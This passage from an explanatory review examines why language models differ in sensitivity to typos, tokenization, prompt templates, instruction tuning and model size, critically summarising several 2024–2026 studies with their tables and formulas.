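| Model finds clauses by their structure | Less accurate | More from the wrong passage | Don't help |
| Model handles very long lines poorly | Less accurate | Less accurate | Help |

To test whether GPT-4o's score was already too low to fall much, the researchers could use one set of runs to find questions that both models get right on the original text, then compare the formats on those questions in new runs. New runs are needed because some of the first correct answers will have been lucky, and the models would tend to miss those questions on a second try in any format. If GPT-4o then loses as much accuracy as GPT-4.1 when the breaks are removed, its steadiness in the original study came from its low score.

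The test should also include newer models. OpenAI removed both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*. OpenAI says the later GPT-5.5 also interprets prompts literally, so it would be a good candidate for testing whether literal interpretation and sensitivity to structure occur together.

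## Do tokenizers explain why models diverge under character noise?

Tokenizers help explain why one wrong character can do so much damage, but they explain little of why some language models degrade more than others. Language models with the same tokenizer can be very robust or very fragile, so training and size seem to matter more. Embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search, do respond more similarly when they share a tokenizer.

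### How one wrong letter changes the tokens

One question in *TokSuite* begins "The capital of Japan is". Leaving out "of" removes one token and doesn't change the others. If someone misspells "Japan" as "Japane", most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues examined split it into "Jap" and "ane", so the model has to recover the word from fragments, as with "doctro".

A misspelling can also cause errors without splitting a word into more tokens. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in a question about the number of days in a week, six of their fourteen models answered incorrectly, although both words are single tokens.

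Tao, Friedland and Kong (*When Is Noise Response Universal?*, 2026) measured how much each kind of noise changes the token sequence. They counted the edits needed to turn the original sequence into the noisy one and divided by the original length. Replacing 10 percent of the characters at random gave a ratio of 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the tokenizer, while dropping 10 percent of the words gave about 0.1. Across all the noise rates, character noise changed the tokens 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words did.

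Part of that ratio arises because character noise affects more words. If each character has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, a five-letter word has a 41 percent chance of containing an error, so character noise damages about four times as many words as dropping 10 percent of them does. For single edits, the paper reports 2.7 to 3.7 disturbed tokens per wrong character and 1.0 to 1.7 per dropped word, so a wrong character disrupts the token sequence more than a missing word, but probably only by a factor of two or three.

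### Do different models decline at the same speed?

Tao and colleagues next increased the noise step by step and compared how fast models got worse. They tested nine embedding models, which developers had trained to give sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors, and scored them by how well their similarities matched human ratings. They fitted each model's scores with a decay curve:

```
quality(ε) / quality(0) = A · e^(−kε) + (1 − A)
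```

Here ε is the share of characters or words that the noise affects, A is the share of quality that noise can destroy, and k is how fast quality declines. A was close to 1 for all nine models, so the formula reduces to simple exponential decay.

With dropped words, k was between 1.41 and 1.57 for every model. A value of 1.5 means a model keeps 64 percent of its quality when 30 percent of the words are missing, and the measured figures were 63 to 65 percent. With random characters, k ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, and the models kept 51 to 63 percent of their quality at a rate of 10 percent. The average damage in these two cases is similar, but the models' scores span 2 points with dropped words and 12 with random characters. The greater harm from character noise therefore does not fully explain why embedding models differ more under it.

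For 18 language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Tao and colleagues used a different measure. They compared each model's next-token probabilities for 1,000 clean sentences with its probabilities for the damaged versions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

```
JS = ½ Σ p · log(p/m) + ½ Σ q · log(q/m),   where m = (p + q)/2
```

For each possible token, p is the probability before the damage and q is the probability after it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS) is 0 if the probabilities don't change and can't exceed log 2, about 0.69. The decay curve is fitted to 1 − JS.

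The next table shows how much the curves varied between models (the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over noise rates). The last column gives the share of the variance in individual results that depended on which model it was:

| Models | Noise | Variation between models | Variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 embedding models | Dropped words | 2.2% | 14% |
| 9 embedding models | Random characters | 14.2% | 60% |
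| 18 language models | Dropped words | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 18 language models | Random characters | 4.8% | 4.6% |

The pattern is the same in both groups but much weaker for language models. Even under character noise, the sentence and its particular errors accounted for more than 95 percent of the variance. The gap also depends on the scale. When Tao and colleagues divided each model's JS by the highest level it reached, instead of using 1 − JS, the variation between language models was 5.7 percent for dropped words and 7.0 percent for random characters.

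These figures measure shifts in probability, not lost accuracy, and a shift can leave the answer unchanged. It can also be sensible, because a sentence full of typos is likely to continue with more of them. At a character noise rate of 10 percent, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct shifted more (0.362) than the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.285), but this does not show that the larger model answers misspelled questions worse.

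### Do models with the same tokenizer react alike?

Tokenizers partly explain the divergence among the embedding models. The variation under character noise was 14.2 percent across all nine models, compared with 8.6 percent among those with BERT's tokenizer and 5.6 percent among those with MiniLM's. But the nine models come from only four base networks, so models that share a tokenizer often share a design and pretraining too, which could also explain the smaller variation.

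A better test is to include a model that reads single characters, so it can't break a word into unfamiliar pieces. Tao and colleagues gave one such model, CANINE, the same further training as three models with ordinary tokenizers. With 10 percent of the characters wrong, CANINE kept 70 percent of its quality and the others kept 49 to 55 percent. With 10 percent of the words missing, all four kept 85 to 90 percent.

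CANINE's advantage fits the tokenizer explanation, but CANINE still lost 30 percent of its quality, almost two thirds of the other models' average loss. If CANINE is otherwise comparable, which we can't establish from one model, most of the harm comes from the wrong letters themselves. Tao and colleagues also report that token disturbance isn't a complete explanation. For the same amount of disturbance, losing a word moved the embedding about three times as far as misspelling one, presumably because a misspelled word still carries some of its meaning.

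Training can matter more than the tokenizer. BERT-large and BGE-large have the same basic network and tokenizer, but only BGE-large was trained to compare sentences. Under character noise, k was 24.2 for BERT-large and 8.0 for BGE-large, a much larger difference than between any two of the nine embedding models.

The paper does not report a comparison between language models that share a tokenizer and those that use different ones, but its results allow a rough comparison. Seven of the 18 models belong to the Qwen2.5 family and use the same tokenizer. At a character noise rate of 10 percent, their JS ranged from 0.266 to 0.363, about four fifths of the range across all 18 models (0.241 to 0.363).

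Tao and colleagues also gave several language models further training on text with character noise. The models became steadier under that noise, with average JS falling from 0.30 to 0.17, even though their tokenizers stayed the same. However, the variation between models rose from about 5 to 12 percent.

The effect on accuracy was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. With 30 percent of characters wrong, the training raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy at classifying film reviews from 55 to 74 percent. But the same model's accuracy at sorting clean news stories fell from 76 to 72 percent, although the paper says performance on clean text did not suffer. On film reviews, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse after the training at every noise rate below 30 percent.

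### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Commercial models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the tokenizer's effect. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş and colleagues therefore trained fourteen models of about a billion parameters each, with the same network design and mix of training text in five languages. The tokenizers came from existing models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. Tokens shared between vocabularies started training with the same vectors.

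Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but some tokenizers fit more text into each token than others. The model with ByT5's byte-level tokenizer trained on 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with XGLM's tokenizer trained on 477. The researchers retrained four models on equal amounts of text to check whether this mattered, and the models' robustness changed little.

The test starts from easy questions that most of the models answer correctly. Native speakers then wrote altered versions, including some with keyboard slips, OCR errors, missing letters or missing spaces. With this noise, the models lost 10 to 19 percent of their clean accuracy in English and 18 to 25 percent in the other four languages.

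The model with TokenMonster's tokenizer lost the least accuracy in English. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this is because the tokenizer represents a word in fewer ways. For example, it doesn't use a separate token for "hello" after a space. The model was also less accurate on clean input to begin with, at 88 percent compared with an average of 95.

The byte-level model lost 14 percent in English, barely less than the average of 15, but tied for the smallest loss in the other languages. Its drawback is that it needs 4.4 tokens for an average English word, while most of the others need fewer than 1.5. Of two released models that read bytes but learn to group them, BLT-1B lost 6 percent in English and 23 percent in the other languages, and Bolmo-1B, tested only in English, lost 23 percent.

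Differences of a few points mean little, because each kind of change was tested on only 28 English questions on average. The model with GPT-4o's tokenizer had the third-smallest loss on keyboard errors and the largest on typos. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained the Llama version from three random starting points. The three models' losses from English noise were 9, 9 and 14 percent, and that 5-point gap is more than half the gap between the best and worst of the fourteen tokenizers. One of the three is also the model in the main comparison, where the paper reports its loss as 15 percent instead of 9.

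The paper's results for noise don't support its conclusion that tokenizer design matters more for robustness than size or training does. With the Llama tokenizer, the loss from English noise fell from 20 percent for a model with 300 million parameters to 15 percent with 1 billion and 9 percent with 7 billion. That range is wider than the one across all fourteen tokenizers at one size.

Companies' own models, which trained on far more text, also lost less than the *TokSuite* models with the same tokenizers:

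| Tokenizer | Loss in the *TokSuite* model | Loss in a released model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 15% | 8% (Llama-3.2-1B) |
| Gemma 2 | 16% | 2% (Gemma-2-2B) |
| Qwen 3 | 16% | 6% (Qwen3-1.7B) |
| Phi-3 | 17% | 8% (Phi-3-mini) |

All eight models were at least 95 percent accurate on the clean English questions, so differences in starting accuracy can't explain the improvement. The released models differ from the others in more than the amount of training, and the Llama row is doubtful if the true loss was 9 percent. Still, Gemma 2's tokenizer evidently doesn't prevent a model from handling typos well.

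Tokenizers made a much larger difference when the letters were unusual Unicode characters, such as circled or double-struck ones. Thirteen models lost between 51 and 61 percent of their accuracy, while the one with XGLM's tokenizer lost 11 percent. That tokenizer converts most such characters to ordinary letters before splitting the text into tokens, so their styling never reaches the model.

This kind of cleaning can also remove information. The tokenizers of XGLM and mBERT turn every run of spaces, tabs and line breaks into a single space. A model using either tokenizer would be unaffected if a document lost its line breaks, but only because the tokenizer removes them anyway.

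### How models put a broken word back together

A model can often cope with a word split into fragments because it reassembles the word internally. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied an extreme case. They gave three models correct text split into single characters, so that a word like "natural" became seven tokens instead of one.

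A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a vector at every position. At every layer, the researchers compared these vectors with those of all the tokens in the vocabulary and kept the five closest matches for each character. They then calculated how much of the normal text had reappeared:

```
recovery = normal tokens found among the matches / normal tokens in the text
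```

On a school science test, recovery reached 97 percent in Gemma-2-9B, 70 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 54 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. In Gemma, most words reappeared in the early layers.

Finding a word in the network doesn't prove that the model uses it, so Yang and colleagues removed it and watched what happened to the answers. From a chosen layer onward, they changed the vector h of each character in a word:

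```
h ← h − ⟨h, w⟩ w
```

Here w is the vector for the whole word. If w has length 1, the subtraction removes exactly the part of h that points in the direction of w. Accuracy fell sharply when the removal began in the early layers and hardly at all when it began late. In Llama, only about a quarter of the words were recoverable in the early layers, but removing those caused much of the drop in accuracy. By the later layers, the models had apparently already used the whole-word information.

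The researchers also interfered with attention, the process by which the model combines information from different positions. When they stopped a word's characters from attending to one another in the first five layers, all three models recovered fewer words. Accuracy fell most when the interference began early.

The two interventions are good evidence that the models rebuild words and rely on the rebuilt versions. The evidence from the first would be stronger if the researchers had also removed the direction of an unrelated word for comparison, since any interference in early layers may do some harm. The recovery score is a poor predictor of which model loses the least accuracy. Qwen had the lowest score of the three but lost only 2.3 points of accuracy, while Llama lost 35.8.

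Yang and colleagues repeated the accuracy test with more models:

| Model | Normal tokens | Single characters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 89.6% | 65.1% | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 92.3% | 85.6% | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 93.3% | 2.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 53.3% | 33.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.8% | 93.3% | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.6% | 52.8% | 35.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.5% | 25.1% | 58.4 |

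The three Qwen models tokenize text identically, yet the smallest lost ten times as much accuracy as the largest, so the difference must come from how the networks process the tokens. Mistral-7B is as large as the best Qwen model, but its accuracy fell to about the level of guessing.

*On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for mathematics problems. Feeding GSM8K to Qwen3-32B one character at a time lowered its accuracy only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent, while Qwen3-0.6B fell from 58.9 to 24.0 percent. The models' replies contained no mention of the strange tokens and no attempt to rebuild the text, which is consistent with the repair happening inside the network.

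In both studies, though, every letter was correct and in the right place. To read a typo, a model also has to detect the wrong letter and discount it, and these experiments don't show how it does that.

### Why scrambled words stay readable

People can usually read a word whose inner letters are in the wrong order. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) examines how much information such scrambling destroys. Of about 1.1 million different words in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English text, only 1,372 (0.12 percent) become indistinguishable from another word when the order of the inner letters is ignored, as "form" and "from" do. When the first and last letters could move as well, the share rose to 1.27 percent.

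Context is enough to resolve most of the ambiguous cases. Sperduti and Moreo took 2.6 million sentences containing one of these words, hid the word, and had BERT choose between the candidates, which it did correctly 96.6 percent of the time. The other words in each sentence were intact, so the test was easier than reading a fully scrambled page. Common pairs also dominate the average. BERT was right 99.7 percent of the time on "form" and "from", but only 39 percent of the time on "spectre" and "sceptre".

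A scrambled English word nearly always contains enough information to identify it, so a model's failure to read one is rarely due to missing information. Sperduti and Moreo describe two earlier studies of whether language models use that information. Cao and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 could handle heavily scrambled text. Wang and colleagues (2025), who introduced a measure called SemRecScore, found that models relied more on the form of the scrambled word than on its context. This makes sense if the letters usually match only one word.

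Sperduti and Moreo also trained small versions of BERT from scratch on Wikipedia text with the inner letters of every word sorted alphabetically. After equal training, the scrambled-text model averaged 0.675 on a set of language tasks, compared with 0.712 for a model trained on normal text. With four times as much training, the scrambled-text model reached 0.709, but this comparison favors it because the normal model didn't get the extra training.

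Sorting a word's inner letters alphabetically always turns "people" into "pelope", so the model can learn "pelope" as an ordinary word. But real typos can change the same word in dozens of ways, each of which splits into different tokens, and most of these misspellings will be rare in the training text. The result suggests that strange tokens are a problem mainly when the model hasn't seen them often enough to learn what they mean.

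### Do models clean up the text before answering?

Zhuo and colleagues tested whether models first write out a clean copy of a badly garbled question, as a person might. They used noise meant to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, inserting an invisible Unicode character after every visible one. This doubles the length of the text and breaks up every word. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 94.1 to 43.4 percent for Qwen3-30B with thinking turned off, and from 93.6 to 10.0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B.

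Qwen wrote out a cleaned version of the question in 67.3 percent of its replies, and Llama in only 5 percent. For Qwen, the result depended on the quality of the copy:

| What Qwen3-30B did | Share of replies | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote a correct copy | 22.4% | 93% |
| Wrote a copy with mistakes | 44.9% | 28% |
| Wrote no copy | 32.7% | 33% |

Answers were better overall when the model rewrote the question, but they were no better with a faulty copy than with no copy. The table doesn't show that copying causes the improvement, because questions that are easier to decipher are also easier to copy and to answer.

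Changing the prompt gives better evidence. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen to remove the meaningless characters before answering, its accuracy rose from 43.4 to 66.0 percent, and a worked example raised it to 78.8 percent. The same example raised Llama's accuracy from 10.0 to 50.8 percent, so Llama could evidently read much more of the noisy text than its first answers suggested. Some of the gain may come from learning that the extra characters are meaningless, rather than from writing out a clean copy of the text.

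Both models still had to recognize the words before they could copy them. Qwen wrote its copies in normal word tokens instead of picking out the letters one by one, so at least part of the cleaning probably happened inside the network before it wrote anything. This noise is much heavier than ordinary typos, and the study doesn't show how often models rewrite text with only a few typos.

One of its side experiments isolates the tokenizer's effect better than any comparison between models. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter "A" after each character, Qwen's accuracy fell to 3.2 percent, lower than when they inserted two letters per character. The tokenizer had merged many of the added letters with their neighbors. When the researchers forced it to keep every character separate, this anomaly disappeared. The model and the text were the same both times, so how the tokenizer split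 the text must have caused the extra drop in accuracy.

### Do GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 have the same tokenizer?

Published code suggests that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o use the same encoding, meaning a vocabulary and its rules, so a difference in tokenizers probably doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 lost so much accuracy on contracts without line breaks and GPT-4o so little. OpenAI's open-source tokenizer library, *tiktoken*, selects an encoding from the model's name. A copy of the relevant file, Gemfury's *tiktoken / model.py*, assigns GPT-4o to o200k_base. Microsoft's *95 references to ModelEncoding*, a code index for a Microsoft library, lists both models under that encoding. This is not OpenAI's own statement about GPT-4.1, but Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and has good reason to count their tokens correctly.

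If the mapping is right, both models received the same tokens for each version of a contract, with or without line breaks, so the tokenizer alone can't explain why they differ. The models may have learned to use those tokens differently. For instance, GPT-4.1 may have relied more on the tokens that mark a new paragraph.

Microsoft lists GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 under the same encoding as GPT-4o. OpenAI's models became much better at repairing the OCR text of the Swiss newspapers between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, although the tokenizer apparently stayed the same.

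## Do size, tuning and architecture explain the differences?

The tokenizer explains little of the variation in sensitivity between language models, so most of it must come from the networks and their training. Larger and instruction-tuned models tend to be less sensitive when only the template changes, but tuning can also make a model more sensitive to typos and rewording. Released models also differ in too many ways at once for a comparison to show which difference is responsible.

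The broadest comparison comes from Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. They tested 50 open models on ARC and MMLU, using five templates that differ only in details such as "Answers:" or "ANSWERS:", one colon or two, and "A." or "A)". They conclude that instruction tuning, more parameters, worked examples in the prompt and a dense design (one that uses all its parameters for every token) all lower sensitivity.

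### What words contribute together

Qin and colleagues measure how combinations of words affect the model's score for the right answer, and whether a new template changes those effects. They do this instead of measuring accuracy. The score v is the log-odds of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model assigns to that answer.

One of their examples is the sentence "He is a green hand", in which "green hand" means a beginner. To find what the two words contribute together, the researchers hide one or both behind a placeholder token and compare the scores:

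```
I(green, hand) = v(both visible) − v(only green) − v(only hand) + v(neither)
```

Suppose the score for "beginner" is 0.3 with both words hidden, 0.5 with only "green" visible, 0.9 with only "hand" visible and 2.0 with both visible. Alone, "green" adds 0.2 and "hand" adds 0.6, so without an interaction the score with both would be 1.1. It is 2.0, so the interaction is 0.9.

Interactions among larger sets of words are calculated the same way, by adding and subtracting the scores of every subset. All the interactions add up exactly to the model's score, but this is true for any function of the words, so it doesn't prove that the network works in these units. The strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions nearly reproduce the score by themselves, which is more informative.

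The sensitivity measure, IPS, compares each strong interaction under two templates:

```
IPS = average of |I₁ − I₂| / ( (|I₁| + |I₂|) / 2 )
```

The measure runs from 0 to 2. In a question about which animal does not lay eggs, the joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.62 to 0.61, which adds almost nothing. The joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, which counts as 2. Any change of sign counts as 2, even one from 0.11 to −0.01, so a small shift in a weak effect can get the maximum score.

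The 50 models scored between 1.27 (Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct) and 1.75 (Mistral-7B). An effect that exactly doubled would score only 0.67, so even the most stable model looks very unstable by this measure.

### Why the answer can stay the same

In the cases the paper illustrates, 60 to 80 percent of the strong interactions were unstable even though the model gave the same answer. An interaction was unstable if its effect changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

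This is possible because the changes can cancel. Suppose three interactions are 3.0, −1.0 and 0.5 under one template, and 1.2, 0.9 and 0.3 under another. The first falls by more than half and the second changes sign, but the total barely moves, from 2.5 to 2.4. The answer is even less likely to change than the total, since the right option only has to score higher than the others.

The arithmetic also exaggerates instability in interactions among many words. Calculating an interaction among eight words involves adding and subtracting 256 scores. If a new template changed each score by a small independent amount, the interaction would typically change by 16 times that amount, compared with twice for a pair of words. Qin and colleagues found that interactions among many words were the least stable, and that all four of their factors mainly stabilized interactions among few words. They call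 the second result unexpected, but this amplification would produce roughly the same two results.

The hidden instability makes no difference to someone who asks one question and gets the right answer, but it would matter if it predicted that the next format will fail. Some evidence suggests it does, since models with higher IPS also changed their answers more often. When the answer changed, only 3 to 7 percent of the interactions were stable. However, a user could also run the question in a second template and compare the answers, which takes much less compute, and the paper doesn't show that IPS predicts failures better than this check.

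### The evidence for each factor

**Instruction tuning.** The paper's scores cover 15 pairs of a base model and its tuned version. On ARC, the tuned version scored lower in every pair except that of OLMoE, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the average drop across all 15 pairs was 0.09. Qin and colleagues suggest that tuned models have learned what a template is for and so attend to the question inside it. They credit supervised fine-tuning, but companies often add other training, such as learning from human preferences, before they release a chat model, so the pairs test the combined effect of all this training.

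**Size.** These are the ARC scores within each series, from the smallest model to the largest:

| Series | IPS by number of parameters |
|---|---|
| Llama-2, base | 7B: 1.72, 13B: 1.63, 70B: 1.51 |
| Llama-2, chat | 7B: 1.69, 13B: 1.54, 70B: 1.43 |
| Qwen2, tuned | 0.5B: 1.67, 1.5B: 1.48, 7B: 1.37, 72B: 1.30 |
| Qwen2.5, tuned | 0.5B: 1.68, 1.5B: 1.68, 3B: 1.61, 7B: 1.57, 14B: 1.45, 32B: 1.43, 72B: 1.27 |
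| Qwen3, tuned | 0.6B: 1.67, 1.7B: 1.64, 4B: 1.48, 8B: 1.50, 14B: 1.43, 32B: 1.41 |
| OLMo 2, tuned | 1B: 1.74, 7B: 1.63, 13B: 1.63, 32B: 1.62 |

The trend is clear in the Llama and Qwen series, but OLMo 2 hardly improved beyond 7 billion parameters. In the first OLMo series, not shown in the table, the 7B base model (1.70) was less steady than the 1B base model (1.63).

Larger models are not always steadier by other measures. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) cites work by Cao and colleagues in which the standard deviation of performance across prompts rose slightly from Llama-2-7B-chat (0.133) to Llama-2-70B-chat (0.156), whereas IPS fell. A weak model has less accuracy to lose, which may explain part of the difference between the two measures. Sclar and colleagues also found large spreads in LLaMA-2-70B.

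**Dense or mixture-of-experts design.** In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so only some of the parameters are active at a time. Since smaller models are less steady, Qin and colleagues matched four of these models with dense ones that have a similar number of active parameters:

| Mixture of experts (active parameters) | IPS | Dense model | IPS |
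|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE, chat (2.7B) | 1.67 | Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | 1.61 |
| OLMoE, base (1B) | 1.71 | OLMo-1B, base | 1.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base (3B) | 1.64 | Qwen3-4B, base | 1.57 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, tuned (3B) | 1.58 | Qwen3-4B, tuned | 1.48 |

The dense model was steadier in every comparison, including on MMLU. But the models in the first pair come from different generations of Qwen, and the dense Qwen3 model has a third more active parameters than the model it is paired with. Judging by the tuned Qwen3 models just smaller and just larger, a dense one with 3 billion parameters would score about 1.54, which would close slightly more than half the gap in the last row.

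The paper's explanation is that a new template may send the same question to different sub-networks. This is plausible, and recording the router's choices would be an easy way to check it, but the paper doesn't report doing so. Mixtral-8x7B, which has 13 billion active parameters, is an exception to the general pattern because its base version was steadier than the dense Mistral-7B.

**Examples in the prompt.** One worked example lowered IPS considerably in every model tested, and further examples helped less. Chatterjee and colleagues found the same with their POSIX index. The size of the effect in the study by Qin and colleagues is uncertain, because the printed prompts with examples also include an instruction to reply with only the letter, while the five templates without examples don't. That instruction could also make the answers more consistent.

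### When tuning makes a model more sensitive

Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, reached a less favorable conclusion about tuning. Standard instruction tuning adjusts a model only for its errors in predicting the response and ignores how well it predicts the prompt. The researchers gave each part its own weight:

```
loss = λp · (errors on prompt tokens) + λr · (errors on response tokens)
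```

Standard tuning has λp = 0 and λr = 1. The experiment covered 35 combinations of these weights on five base models with three sets of training data, for 525 tuned models. POSIX was then measured on altered versions of 5,000 open-ended prompts from the Alpaca collection.

The standard weights gave the lowest sensitivity in only one of the 15 combinations of model and data. This is no worse than chance, since each of the 35 settings would come first less than once in 15 tries on average. However, standard tuning often left a model more sensitive than its base version, and did so for Llama-3-8B with all three datasets. Putting less weight on the response consistently lowered sensitivity.

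The researchers also found that standard tuning made the prompts less probable to the model but left the probability of the responses mostly unchanged. They suspect this harms the model's understanding of instructions.

Qin and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B, so the choice of base model can't explain why the two studies disagree. They found Meta's own tuned version much steadier than the base model (1.47 against 1.66). The tuning data might explain the disagreement, since Meta's training was far more extensive than a run on 1,000 to 150,000 examples.

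But the original POSIX study used the developers' own tuned models, and it also found tuning harmful in some tests. These are the scores of four base models and their tuned versions:

| Change | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template, MMLU | 1.12 → 0.81 | 1.11 → 1.05 | 1.22 → 1.46 | 1.67 → 1.50 |
| Template, Alpaca | 0.20 → 0.16 | 0.15 → 0.15 | 0.22 → 0.12 | 0.37 → 0.19 |
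| Spelling errors, Alpaca | 0.15 → 0.25 | 0.12 → 0.18 | 0.18 → 0.20 | 0.36 → 0.65 |
| Rewording, Alpaca | 0.25 → 0.66 | 0.25 → 0.41 | 0.24 → 0.30 | 0.28 → 0.63 |

Tuning lowered sensitivity to a new template in six of eight comparisons, but raised sensitivity to spelling errors or rewording on open-ended prompts in all eight. Much of the conflict between the studies therefore seems to come from the kinds of change they tested. Qin and colleagues mainly tested templates, while the 2025 study mixed all three kinds.

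Whether tuned models appear steadier also depends on the measure. In another experiment, mainly on Llama-2 models, Qin and colleagues reworded open-ended instructions and still found the tuned models steadier. But rewording affected the tuned Llama-2-7B more than twice as much as the base model when measured by POSIX.

One likely reason is that POSIX compares the probability of whole replies, and tuning tends to concentrate probability on fewer of them. Suppose rewording the prompt lowers the typical probability of each token in a reply from 0.30 to 0.25 in a base model and from 0.90 to 0.60 in a tuned one. POSIX would be 0.18 for the base model and 0.41 for the tuned one, even though the tuned model still assigns its original reply a much higher probability. A higher POSIX score after tuning may therefore reflect a change in the reply's wording rather than worse content.

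### An explanation from calculus

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* deals with a more basic problem, which is why two prompts with the same meaning give different probabilities at all. At any layer, the network represents a prompt as a vector. Call the vectors for the two prompts h₀ and h₁, and their difference Δh. The gradient g shows how quickly the log-probability of the answer changes as each number in h₀ changes. If the two vectors are close, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

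```
log P(answer | h₁) − log P(answer | h₀) ≈ g · Δh
```

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the size of such a product can't exceed the lengths of the two vectors multiplied together:

```
| log P(answer | h₁) − log P(answer | h₀) | ≤ ‖g‖ · ‖Δh‖   (approximately)
```

If the right side were near zero, the two prompts would have to give nearly the same probability. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance ‖Δh‖ grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product on the right side still grew. The paper concludes that language models push prompts with the same meaning apart, whereas ResNet, an image classifier, drew pictures of the same kind of object together through most of its layers.

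This argument has several problems. The product is only an upper bound, so a large value doesn't mean that the probability changes much. If g and Δh are at right angles, the approximate change is zero however far apart the prompts are. The approximation also assumes that the vectors are close, which is hard to reconcile with a distance of 70. The comparison with ResNet is also uneven, because the paper rescaled the image vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between them to 2, but evidently didn't rescale the language model's vectors. Part of the growth could therefore come from vectors getting longer in later layers.

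In another experiment, the researchers replaced one prompt's vector with the other's partway through the network. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC, the average gap in log-probability was 2.49 without the replacement, a twelvefold difference in probability. Replacing the vector a quarter of the way through reduced the gap to 1.66, and replacing it three quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73. This confirms that these vectors carry the difference. But making two computations more alike is bound to make their results more alike, so the experiment doesn't explain why the vectors differ more in one model than in another.

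Qin and colleagues compared such distances between models. The tuned model's vectors were closer together in 9 of 15 pairs by distance and in 7 of 15 by angle, so tuning had no consistent effect. They conclude that these measures are too coarse, partly because the results disagree with IPS. That reasoning is circular, and the results also fit poorly with a theory in which distance drives sensitivity.

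*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* also found that the template usually explained more of the variation in the model's raw next-token scores than the question did. But several of the twelve templates don't end with "Answer:" or ask for a letter, so the reply could easily start with a word such as "The". That lowers the score of every letter at once without affecting which letter the model prefers. Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in probability ranking. All eleven models in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* are also small, with at most 4 billion parameters.

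The paper's ranking of changes is more useful. In most tests, typos moved the vectors furthest, followed by changes to spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. The large effect of typos is consistent with how they break words into unfamiliar tokens.

### Close calls flip more easily

A simpler explanation is that the same template effect changes the answer only when the margin between the best option and the runner-up is small. If a model gives B a probability of 0.52 and C 0.48, a template that lowers the log-odds of B by 0.5 reduces B's probability to 0.40, and the answer changes to C. If B starts at 0.95, the same shift reduces it to 0.92, and the answer stays B.

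In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this with three small models and twelve templates on CommonsenseQA. They measured a model's confidence on each question as the probability of its top choice, averaged over the templates. In all three models, confidence was highest on questions where the results agreed across templates, and it fell as the results diverged. A model could be confidently right in one template and confidently wrong in another, so this result isn't true by definition, but it is only a correlation.

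The margin explains which questions flip better than it explains which models are steadiest. Zhuo and colleagues warn that confidence levels can't be compared between models. They also tested programming problems and calculated how often two templates disagreed about whether a model's solution was correct:

| Model | Problems solved | Disagreement between templates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 0.15 |
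| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3-70B | 70.8% | 0.07 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 57.9% | 0.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.7% | 0.10 |

GPT-4o solved the most problems but was among the least steady. On the hard problems, Llama-3-70B tended to fail under every template, while GPT-4o often succeeded under some. A model can therefore look less steady because it sometimes solves problems that another model always fails, which is better for a user who can try again.

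Sadrieh found that the interaction between template and question accounted for an average of 54 percent of the variability in individual results across four models, and more than 70 percent on some tasks. This means a template that helps on one question often hurts on another. So we can tell from a narrow margin that an answer is at risk, but not which template will change it.

A much larger test gives only indirect support. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen-plus on 12,000 instructions in eleven versions each, and another model graded the replies from 1 to 100. Grades varied less across versions for instructions with higher average grades, and the relationship accounted for 70 percent of the variance. Much of this could be arithmetic, because a low grade affects both measures. If ten versions score 95 and one scores 20, the low score reduces the average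 from 95 to 88 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to about 22. Some versions also changed the task itself by making the request vaguer or burying it in irrelevant text.

### Has the model seen this format before?

A model may do best with formats that were common in its training text. That would help explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better with opposite notations on the same exam, since OpenAI could have trained them on different mixtures of text.

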